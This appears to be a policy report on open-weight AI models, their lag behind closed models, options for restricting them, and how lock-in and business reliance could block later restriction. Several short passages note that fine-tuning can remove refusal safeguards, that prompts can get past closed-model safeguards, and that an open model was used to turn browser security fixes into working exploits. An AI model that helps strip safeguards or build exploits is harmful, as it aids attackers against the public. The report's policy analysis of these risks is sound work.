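# Does Dependence on Open-Weight AI Models Make Later Restriction Harder?

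## What are open weights, and what does the "safe now, dangerous later" position claim?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through servers that its developer or a partner controls. Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Many people call open-weight models "open source", although their developers may keep the training data and code private.

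Governments and companies disagree about whether anyone should limit the publication of such models. One common view, the "safe now, dangerous later" position, is that today's open models are safe enough to publish, but that more capable future models may not be, and that governments or developers should hold those back.

### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. During training, software adjusts these numbers over a vast quantity of examples until the outputs meet the developer's objective. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished weights takes very little of either because they are ordinary computer files.

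*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes in detail what changes once a model's weights are public. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote the report for the president. One change is that outsiders can fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on their own data, such as text in a language the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. It also lets a malicious user remove the safeguards that make a model decline dangerous requests, and then share the altered version. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, often with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer can watch for this and respond. Some open models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone alters them. According to The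 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks that evaluators gave it in 2026.

Outsiders can also host the model, which means running it on their own or rented computers to answer requests. Hospitals and banks value this because confidential data never has to reach the developer. Outside hosting can also help when a developer runs out of capacity. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that the company's plan to publish the weights by July 27 would let other organisations host the model themselves.

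Nobody can take back weights once they have been released. A developer can delete the files from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them by other means. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no one party can control it. Some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses, but NTIA judged these hard to enforce. An old copy keeps working as long as somebody has a machine to run it on, but it does not improve, so its owner depends on future releases to keep up with the field. A restriction therefore mostly affects models that nobody has published yet.

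### How far open models trail closed ones

New capabilities have generally appeared in closed models before open ones, which gives governments some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". It ends for each capability once an open model has it.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap in overall capability between open and closed models. He took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo,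 was 177 days behind.

These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap has widened by a day each day since. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days). The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of AI progress, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, a government that can examine unreleased models has more time to prepare than one that learns of them at launch.

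An overall score can hide differences in the abilities that worry security officials most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found a lag in cyber capability about twice as long as Raschka's overall figure. The top open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and based on its own evaluations, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so Epoch's later, larger figure is weak evidence that the gap has widened again. On either estimate, a government that begins work when a closed model first shows a dangerous cyber skill has well under a year before an open model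 is likely to match it.

### Three kinds of restriction

In this report, a restriction is a binding limit on the developer, the companies that distribute the model, or the customer.

A limit on publication applies to the developer. NTIA described a version in which the government would forbid the open sharing of certain weights and let the public use those models only on hosted servers. A company that had trained a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen could still sell supervised access to it, but could not post the weights. Such a rule applies only where the country that passes it has jurisdiction, and NTIA warned that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not adopt similar limits. That warning is more relevant in December 2026 than it was in 2024, because the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from China, and an American limit would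 not have stopped its publication.

A limit on hosting or distribution applies to intermediaries. A government could order platforms such as Hugging Face to keep restricted weights off their sites, or forbid cloud companies to run a specific model for their customers. Determined users could still share copies with each other. But the largest models generally need data-centre hardware, so NTIA expected legal tools such as takedown requests to work better against large or heavily used models.

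A limit on purchase or use applies to the customer. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would forbid an American bank from running Kimi on its own servers, even if it had downloaded the weights months earlier. The weights would stay online for everyone else, including criminals.

The differences matter for politics as well as for safety. A use ban immediately takes away something customers already have, while a limit on publication lets them keep their existing weights and denies them only later improvements. The use ban would probably provoke a quicker and angrier response, even where customers lose more from the limit on publication in the long run.

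### Who has held the position, and what would change their minds

The position combines a judgement about the present with a conditional promise about the future. The judgement is usually about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA would count a risk as marginal only after comparing the open model with three things: closed models of the same sort, other technologies such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the one before it, every release can pass that last comparison while the total risk climbs. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

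Acting on the promise requires a trigger and someone with the authority to respond. Those who make the promise have described these in very uneven detail.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the NTIA study, which received 332 public comments. The agency considered three options: restricting weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. In July 2024 it chose monitoring, concluding that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time" but should preserve the option to do so for certain classes of model. It found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

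To decide when to act, NTIA proposed that officials keep a list of specific risks, each with measurable indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. Crossing a threshold would prompt officials to consider intervening, but restrictions would need significant evidence that the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. An appendix gives the example of an AI model that helps somebody build a weapon. The indicators are how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to buy. If the model helps only people with a specialised doctorate, and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, the government does nothing. If it helps an average adult under the same supply rules, the suggested response is to restrict open weights and access to closed models of that class. For many of the cases in between, officials could control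 the materials instead. NTIA offered this example as a template and left specialists to set the real thresholds.

NTIA named the federal government as the body that would impose any restrictions. The government might use existing statutes such as the Export Administration Act, or it might need new legislation from Congress. NTIA did not examine the legal authority in detail, and it noted that some commenters thought the First Amendment would protect the sharing of weights. It also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It warned that without better monitoring, the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after developers had built or released it.

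The evidence for "safe now" is also dated. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did, and it called the marginal cyber risk unclear. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. This does not settle the marginal risk, since closed models may do the same for people who can get past their safeguards. But the 2024 assessment describes much weaker models than today's.

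Meta was the most prominent American publisher of open weights when NTIA was writing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed its plans in an April 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta was releasing Llama 3 that day in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and he hoped to release a 405-billion-parameter version later in the year. Asked how far AI would go in replacing programmers, Zuckerberg rejected the idea of "a single threshold of intelligence" and expected progress to come as a series of separate capabilities, such as handling images, reasoning and memory. He was talking about AI in general, not setting a release policy, but if he was right, waiting for a dangerous level would be difficult in practice. There may be no one model at which "later" obviously begins, and officials would have to watch many abilities at once, much as NTIA proposed.

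The clearest recent statement comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models and competes with open developers. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that on July 27, 2026, after Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies had signed a letter against restricting open weights, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that banning their use by American businesses would do little for safety, because people planning cyber or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

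Amodei nonetheless thinks that open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones, since guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He worries most about biology, because a capable model might help an attacker make a pandemic virus quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore asks for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would establish whether openness adds risk in a given case and whether developers can reduce it.

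This is a trigger of a sort, but Amodei does not define "sufficiently capable", name a body to run the tests, or explain what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer of a failing model may not publish its weights, then mandatory testing limits publication of that model, though not of open models as a category. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government's agreement, and thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China shares the interest in preventing them.

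A developer can also decide on its own when to release a model's weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 while it completed safety work. Z.ai then chose to release them, and by mid-October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cyber capability.

Others, including the blogger Scott Alexander, have also argued for waiting. The objection to all these arguments is that businesses, researchers and governments build on open models while they are freely available, which gives them reasons to resist a restriction when evidence for one arrives. If that resistance is strong enough, allowing open weights while they are safe makes it harder to restrict them once they are dangerous.

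## How could reliance on a technology block its later regulation?

Reliance on a technology can obstruct its regulation because companies that profit from it may lobby against restrictions, users may face rising costs to switch, and officials may defend programmes they have built on it. American courts may also require an agency to consider people who relied on an earlier policy. Economists and political scientists described most of this decades before anyone released an open-weight model, so applying their work to AI takes some inference.

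In this report, dependence means how much a user would lose if open models became unavailable or stopped improving, even after switching to the best alternative. A hospital that could easily switch to an equally good closed model is not very dependent, however often it uses the open one. Dependence matters politically when it creates a constituency, a group that would lose from a restriction and can act against it.

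### Who would organise against a restriction

The whole population would share the main benefit of restricting dangerous open weights, which is a lower chance of a serious attack. The costs would fall mostly on the companies that publish, host and build on the models. The economist Mancur Olson explained why a group like these companies is more likely to organise than the general public.

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. Each member of a large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others. Large groups therefore organise only if someone compels members to contribute or offers them a separate benefit for joining. Small groups can sometimes organise without either, because a single member may gain enough to make the effort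 worthwhile.

Suppose a campaign costs C and brings a group a total gain of V. A member who receives a fraction F of that gain will pay for the whole campaign alone if F × V is greater than C. For example, if defeating a restriction would save an industry $1 billion and the campaign costs $10 million, any company that would receive more than 1% of the savings has a reason to fund it alone. If 100,000 small users would share the same $1 billion equally, each would gain only $10,000, so none of them would fund the campaign alone.

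This fits the July 2026 letter against restricting open weights, whose signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. A hospital that runs an open model to keep patient records on site might lose more from a restriction, relative to its size, but it has little reason to hire a lobbyist. Olson also noticed that the largest members of a small group tend to bear a disproportionate share of the costs, while the others benefit for free. The amount of lobbying is therefore a poor measure of dependence, since the most dependent users may be among those who lobby least.

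Some companies, such as developers of closed models, have a concentrated interest in restricting open-weight models because they could gain customers. But a chip maker that sells to everyone who hosts a model may oppose restriction even before anyone depends on open-weight models.

If dependence causes opposition to restriction, that opposition should grow with use. Companies should lobby harder as more of their business runs on open models, and similar companies that never adopted them should mostly stay out of the debate. Small users should appear mainly through trade associations or hosting platforms that they joined for other reasons. If the same few companies lobby just as hard at the start as they do years later, their commercial interest is enough to explain the opposition.

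### Why switching can become more expensive over time

Olson's theory explains who fights a restriction, but not what determines the size of their losses. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied how such losses can grow. He showed that when a technology improves as more people adopt it, chance early events can lock an economy into it, even if it is not the better technology. Ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

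*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier working paper, sets out the model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Under increasing returns, each adoption makes that technology more valuable to the next adopter.

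Suppose that people who initially prefer A value it 10 points more than B, and that each adoption adds one point to the value of the technology chosen. If B happens to get 11 adopters ahead, the next person who initially prefers A will choose B anyway. So will everyone after that, and B's lead will keep growing. To get that person to choose A instead, a government would need to offer a subsidy worth just over one point. Ten adopters later, the subsidy would need to be worth just over 11 points.

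Arthur compares this kind of lock-in to an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road. Small rewards to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch, but a binding rule can work, as when Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967. Lock-in of this sort makes a restriction on open models more expensive, but not impossible. It may also make the restriction politically unattainable, depending on who would bear the expense and how well organised they are.

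The political scientist Paul Pierson brought these ideas into the study of government. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, takes from Arthur four conditions that produce increasing returns, and all of them have plausible counterparts in open models:

- **Set-up costs.** A bank that hosts its own model has to buy or rent suitable computers and get the system through its security checks. It then has a reason to keep using what it has paid for.
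- **Learning.** Engineers become better at fine-tuning and repairing the models they already know.
- **Coordination.** A product can become more useful as other people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the subject, gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge that its neighbours also use. Popular open models likewise attract tools and adapted versions that outsiders share.
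- **Expectations.** Software companies want to build on models that will still have support in a few years, so a belief that one family will last can help it to do so.

These investments may tie a user to open weights in general or only to one family of models. A business that can replace Kimi with Amazon's Ergo in an afternoon would lose little from a ban on Chinese models, but it could still lose a great deal from a limit on publishing open weights from any country.

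The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. In Pierson's summary, they argue that investors can profit by backing the better long-run option early, so markets should avoid most foreseeable mistakes. By the same reasoning, a bank that expects a restriction on future open models should keep a closed supplier ready. A warning would then limit dependence before the restriction arrived, though it would do very little if nobody believed it.

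Pierson grants that the argument has merit for markets but considers it much weaker in politics. Voters and officials have no equivalent of prices to show them that a policy is failing, and an institution that performs badly has few rivals that could replace it. Politicians also tend to have short time horizons, and the rules of most political institutions favour the status quo. In the United States, continuing to allow open weights requires no vote, while a new statute to restrict them must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs the president's signature.

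The best evidence of lock-in would be a switching cost that rises from year to year, especially for users who have fine-tuned a model or built their own hosting. This cost is the one-off and continuing expense of moving a comparable task from an open model to a closed one. If it is flat or falling, there are probably no increasing returns, even if the number of users has grown rapidly. Arthur assumes that adopters choose once and never switch, so his result will fit open models badly if their users change models every few months.

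### Policies that create their own defenders

Governments also affect how many people will defend a technology. In what political scientists call policy feedback, a policy changes who is organised and what they want, and so changes later politics. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews the research. For instance, after Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand further improvements. In Sweden, the government gave trade unions authority over unemployment funds, so individual workers had a strong reason to join. The policy thus supplied the kind of separate benefit that Olson thought large groups needed.

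People can also lock in a policy without much organisation, by making plans around it. Pierson compares Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to privatise pensions. American workers' contributions paid for the pensions of people who had already retired. A move to private savings would have required those workers to fund their parents' retirement and their own at the same time. Britain's earnings-related scheme was less mature, so the double payment was a much smaller problem, and Thatcher managed a major shift towards private provision where Reagan could not.

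In 2024 the US government mostly permitted open-weight models. NTIA recommended monitoring them and did not propose paying anyone to use them. Permission alone probably produces weaker policy feedback than a pension does, because it creates no payments to protect and no office to run them. Feedback should be stronger where a government funds open models or builds public services on them, since officials then have their own programme to defend.

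Visible signs of feedback would include new organisations that form after a policy begins, draw members or money from it, and campaign to extend it. Lock-in is harder to see. Pierson points out that it often appears as an absence of conflict, because people stop proposing alternatives that have come to seem unrealistic. A legislature that never debates limits on open weights may be locked in, or its members may think the models are safe. A researcher could try to tell which by looking at how legislators treat closed models with the same dangerous abilities, or at a country with similar concerns about AI where few businesses use open weights.

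Feedback can also work against a policy. Middle-class reformers came to regard the Civil War pensions as scandalous patronage, which made them wary of new federal social spending. If investigators traced a serious attack to an open model, the victims and their insurers might form a constituency for restriction. Pierson also warns that the research offers many persuasive examples but little evidence of how often such effects occur. The research is therefore a good reason to look for feedback from open models, but it is a poor basis for predicting how strong that feedback will be.

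### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can still change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

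*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Later generations understood the damage but found change much harder. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, meaning that other technologies had developed around the car, so changing one meant changing many. Genus and Stirling connect the idea to Arthur's work on lock-in. Lock-in describes how switching becomes harder over time, and Collingridge's dilemma adds that evidence about a technology's effects arrives slowly.

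Supporters of the "safe now, dangerous later" position are in effect betting that the harms of AI are easier to foresee than those of cars were. The lag between closed and open models gives officials some warning, and evaluators can test for dangerous abilities directly. But these tests don't measure how many people will misuse an ability or how much damage they will do. A few months' warning may also be too little time for businesses to move off systems they have spent years building.

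Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open and, where the cost of fixing a mistake is unknown, choosing options with low fixed costs. A government department that uses an open model, for example, might keep its software compatible with a closed one. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that people who cannot predict any harm cannot know how much flexibility to buy. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. AI seems to fit this description fairly well, since capability tests provide some prediction, though not a reliable one. Croy proposes that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

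One could check for the dilemma by estimating the cost of the same rule at two dates, such as a rule that forbids cloud companies from hosting models above a stated level of cyber capability. If Collingridge was right, officials at the later date will have better evidence of harm, but the rule will cost more. If the evidence improves while the cost stays about the same, waiting was worthwhile.

### What American courts ask about reliance

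Reliance can also make it legally harder for an agency to change its policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed the Federal Communications Commission's decision to treat isolated swear words on television as indecent after years of tolerating them. The Court upheld the change, holding that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency must give a more detailed justification if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if the old policy "engendered serious reliance interests".

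The Court enforced that requirement in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the United States as children. The Court set the decision aside, partly because the department had not considered how people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees, started businesses or bought homes. The government argued that the programme had never conferred any rights and offered protection for only two years at a time. The Court thought this might weaken the reliance interests but did not excuse the department from considering them. The department could still have decided that other concerns mattered more.

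Neither case involved AI, but the test would be demanding for some restrictions on open models. Suppose an agency had formally approved open models for use by federal contractors and later withdrew its approval. It would have to consider:

- which contractors had invested because of the approval, and how much they would lose;
- whether the agency had warned them that the approval might be temporary;
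- whether a transition period or an exemption for existing weights would reduce the harm;
- why any earlier finding that the models were safe no longer held.

The last question might be the easiest, since new capability tests could provide the answer.

Reliance in this legal sense is narrower than dependence, because a company can depend heavily on open models without having acted on any government policy. NTIA's 2024 report advised the president and was not binding, so a developer who trusted it might have no reversal to challenge. The test also applies only to agencies, so Congress can restrict open weights by statute without satisfying it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts agency decisions made under it from the usual provisions for judicial review, so courts might never apply the test to an export control that limited publication, although a constitutional challenge would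 remain possible.

If reliance on a technology makes it legally harder to restrict in practice, we would expect agencies to grant long transition periods and explain at length how they weighed users' investments. We would also expect challengers to cite money they spent because of the earlier policy, and judges to send back rules that ignored that spending. A court that struck down a restriction on First Amendment grounds would be protecting speech, not reliance.

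### Obstacles that would remain without dependence

Restrictions can fail for reasons other than political resistance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that controlling a risk takes some mix of technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Dependence mainly weakens the ability to build political support. Early release may create three other obstacles that would exist even if no legitimate business had ever used an open model.

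The most obvious obstacle to restricting an open-weight model is that nobody can recall published weights, even if every user supports a recall. Dependence is a separate obstacle, because users would object to losing the model even if a recall were possible. The permanence of weights does not prevent a limit on future releases, but a business that depends on open-weight models may resist that too.

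The second obstacle is that marginal risk is measured against a rising baseline. Suppose officials block any release that adds more than 5 units of risk. Twenty successive models that each add 3 units will all pass, and together they will add 60. If the twentieth model had been released first, it would have added all 60 units and officials would have blocked it.

This way of measuring is accurate for a single release. If criminals already have nineteen models that are nearly as useful to them, blocking the twentieth prevents only 3 units of risk. The problem is judging each release separately when officials can see that a series is coming. They could measure every release against the same fixed date, which would reveal the accumulated total but would not recall the weights already released. The baseline can also fall, for example when most people have repaired a software flaw that an old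 model can exploit. Releases that pass only because similar open models are already available would be evidence that a rising baseline is blocking restriction.

The third obstacle is supply from other countries, which an American limit on publication would not stop. Early release in one country may add to that supply if foreign developers learn from the published models, but they may well have released their own anyway. If foreign supply makes a restriction futile, an agreement covering the main producing countries should make restriction much more attractive, even with the same number of dependent users at home.

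In practice these obstacles tend to appear together. A company that would lose money from a restriction has a strong incentive to argue in public that similar weights are already available, or that Chinese developers will fill the gap. Those arguments may be correct even if the company makes them because it is dependent. Its response to an offer of a subsidised move to an equally good closed model would be more informative than its public statements. If the move ends its opposition, dependence was probably the main obstacle. If officials themselves still conclude that the restriction would achieve too little, the obstacle is the existing weights, the baseline or foreign supply.

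## How much do businesses and researchers depend on open models, and what would they lose?

Most businesses that use open models could probably switch to closed ones at a modest cost. Switching would be harder for companies that have fine-tuned their own versions, makers of products that have to work offline, and researchers who study weights directly. The size of each group is hard to estimate because the public data mostly covers the customers who can switch most easily.

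### What each restriction would take away

If publication of open models is limited, a company that already runs its own loses only the later improvements. This loss starts at zero and grows as other models improve, but it is capped because the company can switch to a closed model once its old one falls too far behind. If the missed improvements are worth M and a complete switch would cost S, the company loses the smaller of the two. A ban on using any open model would make it pay S immediately.

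Many customers use open models without having a copy of the weights. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks host the models and charge for access, much as a closed developer does. A limit on hosting would cut these customers off even if owning the weights remained legal. They could download the weights and run the model themselves, but that takes expensive hardware. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other challenge. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that businesses will adopt open models faster than they learn to run them.

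Customers seem to want the newest models. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of models from different developers, publishes its traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put Kimi K3.1 Pro seventh in the week to December 7, 2026, about a month after its weights came out. Amazon's Ergo, on the list for the first time, handled 2.5 trillion tokens that week. Over the previous thirty days, traffic to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell 37%, while traffic to an updated version rose 141%. A publication limit would therefore deprive these customers of something they value, though people who change models this readily are unlikely to face a very large S.

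### How much businesses use open models

Estimates of open models' share of use range from 19% to 79%, mainly because they count different things. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a gateway to AI models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) covers its traffic from May to September 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers the year to November 2025, and OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) continues the series. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives August 2026 figures from a similar gateway run by the cloud company Vercel. Menlo Ventures' annual report, *2026* (2026), focuses on businesses. Menlo is a venture-capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

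| Source | What it counts | Period | Open share of use | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Tokens on OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens on OpenRouter | Late 2025 | About a third | – |
| OpenRouter | Tokens on OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 78% | Just over a quarter |
| Constellation Research | Tokens on Vercel's gateway | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
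| Kitson | Tokens on Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 56% | – |
| Menlo Ventures | Use by businesses | 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Mozilla | Developers using any open model | 2026 | 79% | – |

Token counts weight cheap, repetitive work heavily. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, reread instructions and files at each step. In October 2026, the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request. In November, agents sent 79% of the tokens but only 21% of the requests. Much of this traffic probably goes to whichever adequate model is cheapest. A single DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026).

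Spending can understate how much businesses depend on open models. If a hospital pays $500 for an open model and the closed equivalent would cost $5,000, only the $500 counts towards open models' share of spending, although switching to the closed model would cost the hospital another $4,500.

A common claim is that open models have a third of usage but 4% of revenue. Mozilla made this claim when it launched its report in July 2026, and its chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), extended it to a third of "the world's AI work" in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* The two numbers seem to come from different studies. Carey (2026) explains in *Mozilla Report* that Mozilla analysed OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token dataset, in which open models reached about a third of tokens by late 2025. The 4% matches Nagle and Yue's figure for the summer of 2025, when open models had only 21%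 of tokens. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for 20% and 4%, which are consistent with each other. But OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market at the time, so neither pair of figures describes the world's AI work.

Both versions are also out of date for OpenRouter itself, where open models now account for more than a quarter of spending. Businesses in general appear to have moved more slowly. Menlo Ventures found that open models' share of business use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending stayed at 4%. Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but Vercel's June figures also suggest slow adoption. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open model in production.

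Figures for Chinese models also need care, because they vary with the period and the traffic counted. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open models reached nearly 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in some weeks of 2025 but averaged 13% over the year. By November 2026 the share was far higher. Yicai Global's figures imply that Chinese models had 85% of the tokens among the nine most popular models and at least 53% of all OpenRouter traffic.

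Downloads from Hugging Face measure interest better than use, since a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, or download ten and use none. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that Chinese developers had 17% of downloads of new open models over the previous year, against 15.8% for American ones. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, added up downloads since 2023 for six leading developers and found the two countries level in August 2025, at about 300 million each.

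The best-known figure about startups is one investor's impression. In August 2025 The Economist quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on the startups that pitch to the firm. He put the chance that "they're using a Chinese open-source model" at 80%. VC Cafe reported this as up to 80% of pitches, and others applied it to new American startups in general. But Casado was talking about companies seeking money from his firm, and it is unclear from the quotation whether he meant all of them or only those building on open models. If a quarter of the startups use open models, and 80% of those chose Chinese ones, then Chinese models appear in 20% of pitches rather than 80%.

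The gateway figures also leave out many of the customers with the most to lose. OpenRouter's data excludes use on cloud platforms and companies' own computers, and Nagle and Yue excluded fine-tuned models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". He reports that Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day through models that its customers have customised. That is more than 280 trillion a week, compared with the 250 trillion that OpenRouter handled for all models, open and closed, in the last full week of November.

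### What it would cost to switch

Customised models are probably the hardest part of an open system to replace. A company that switches to a closed model can reuse its training data, but not the weights it has adjusted. It has to pay for fine-tuning again, if the developer offers it, and may get worse results. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counts more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Many of these may be experiments or compressed copies, so the number is only a rough guide to how much businesses have invested.

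The company must also test the new model on its own tasks, since two models with similar benchmark scores can fail on different tasks. Then it has to rewrite prompts and adjust the software around the model. Large users have often done some of this already. Vercel's customers who send more than 10 million requests a month regularly use 35 models on average, while those who send 100 to 1,000 use one. Krikorian advises developers to keep a second model ready for production so that they can switch cheaply. His advice is for companies that mainly use closed models, but it applies equally to those that mainly use open ones.

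In 2025, inertia seemed to favour closed models. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. They could not tell whether the gap came from switching costs, trust in familiar brands or reluctance to use foreign models.

Rules on where data may go are harder to work around. Mozilla reports that 47 countries restrict foreign processing of critical workloads, so a company in one of them may be unable to send its data to an American closed model. Hospitals and banks elsewhere may have less trouble using closed models, which Mozilla says still lead in ready-made compliance, including with American health-privacy law. Some products cannot rely on a remote model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, for which even a delay of tens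 of milliseconds is too long.

The last component is price. Suppose a startup sends 10 billion tokens a month to a hosted open model. OpenRouter's figures for November 2026 allow a rough estimate of what it pays:

- Agents paid $0.12 per million tokens. They accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending, so the average price across all customers was $0.12 × 0.79 ÷ 0.54, or about $0.176.
- Open models had 73% of tokens and roughly 25% of spending. Their average price was therefore $0.176 × 0.25 ÷ 0.73, or about $0.06.
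- Closed models had 27% of tokens and roughly 75% of spending, which gives about $0.49.

The startup now pays about $600 a month. At the average price of closed models, it would pay $4,900 a month, or just over $50,000 more a year.

That is probably too high, because customers tend to buy closed models for harder work and the startup could choose a cheap one. Nagle and Yue estimated what would have happened in 2025 if every user of an open model had moved to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. The extra spending would have equaled 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's total revenue. These users accounted for only about 4.2% of that revenue, so their bills would have risen by 24% to 84%. The startup would pay roughly $150 to $500 more a month. If an engineer who costs $15,000 a month spent two weeks on the move, that $7,500 would exceed a full year of the increase.

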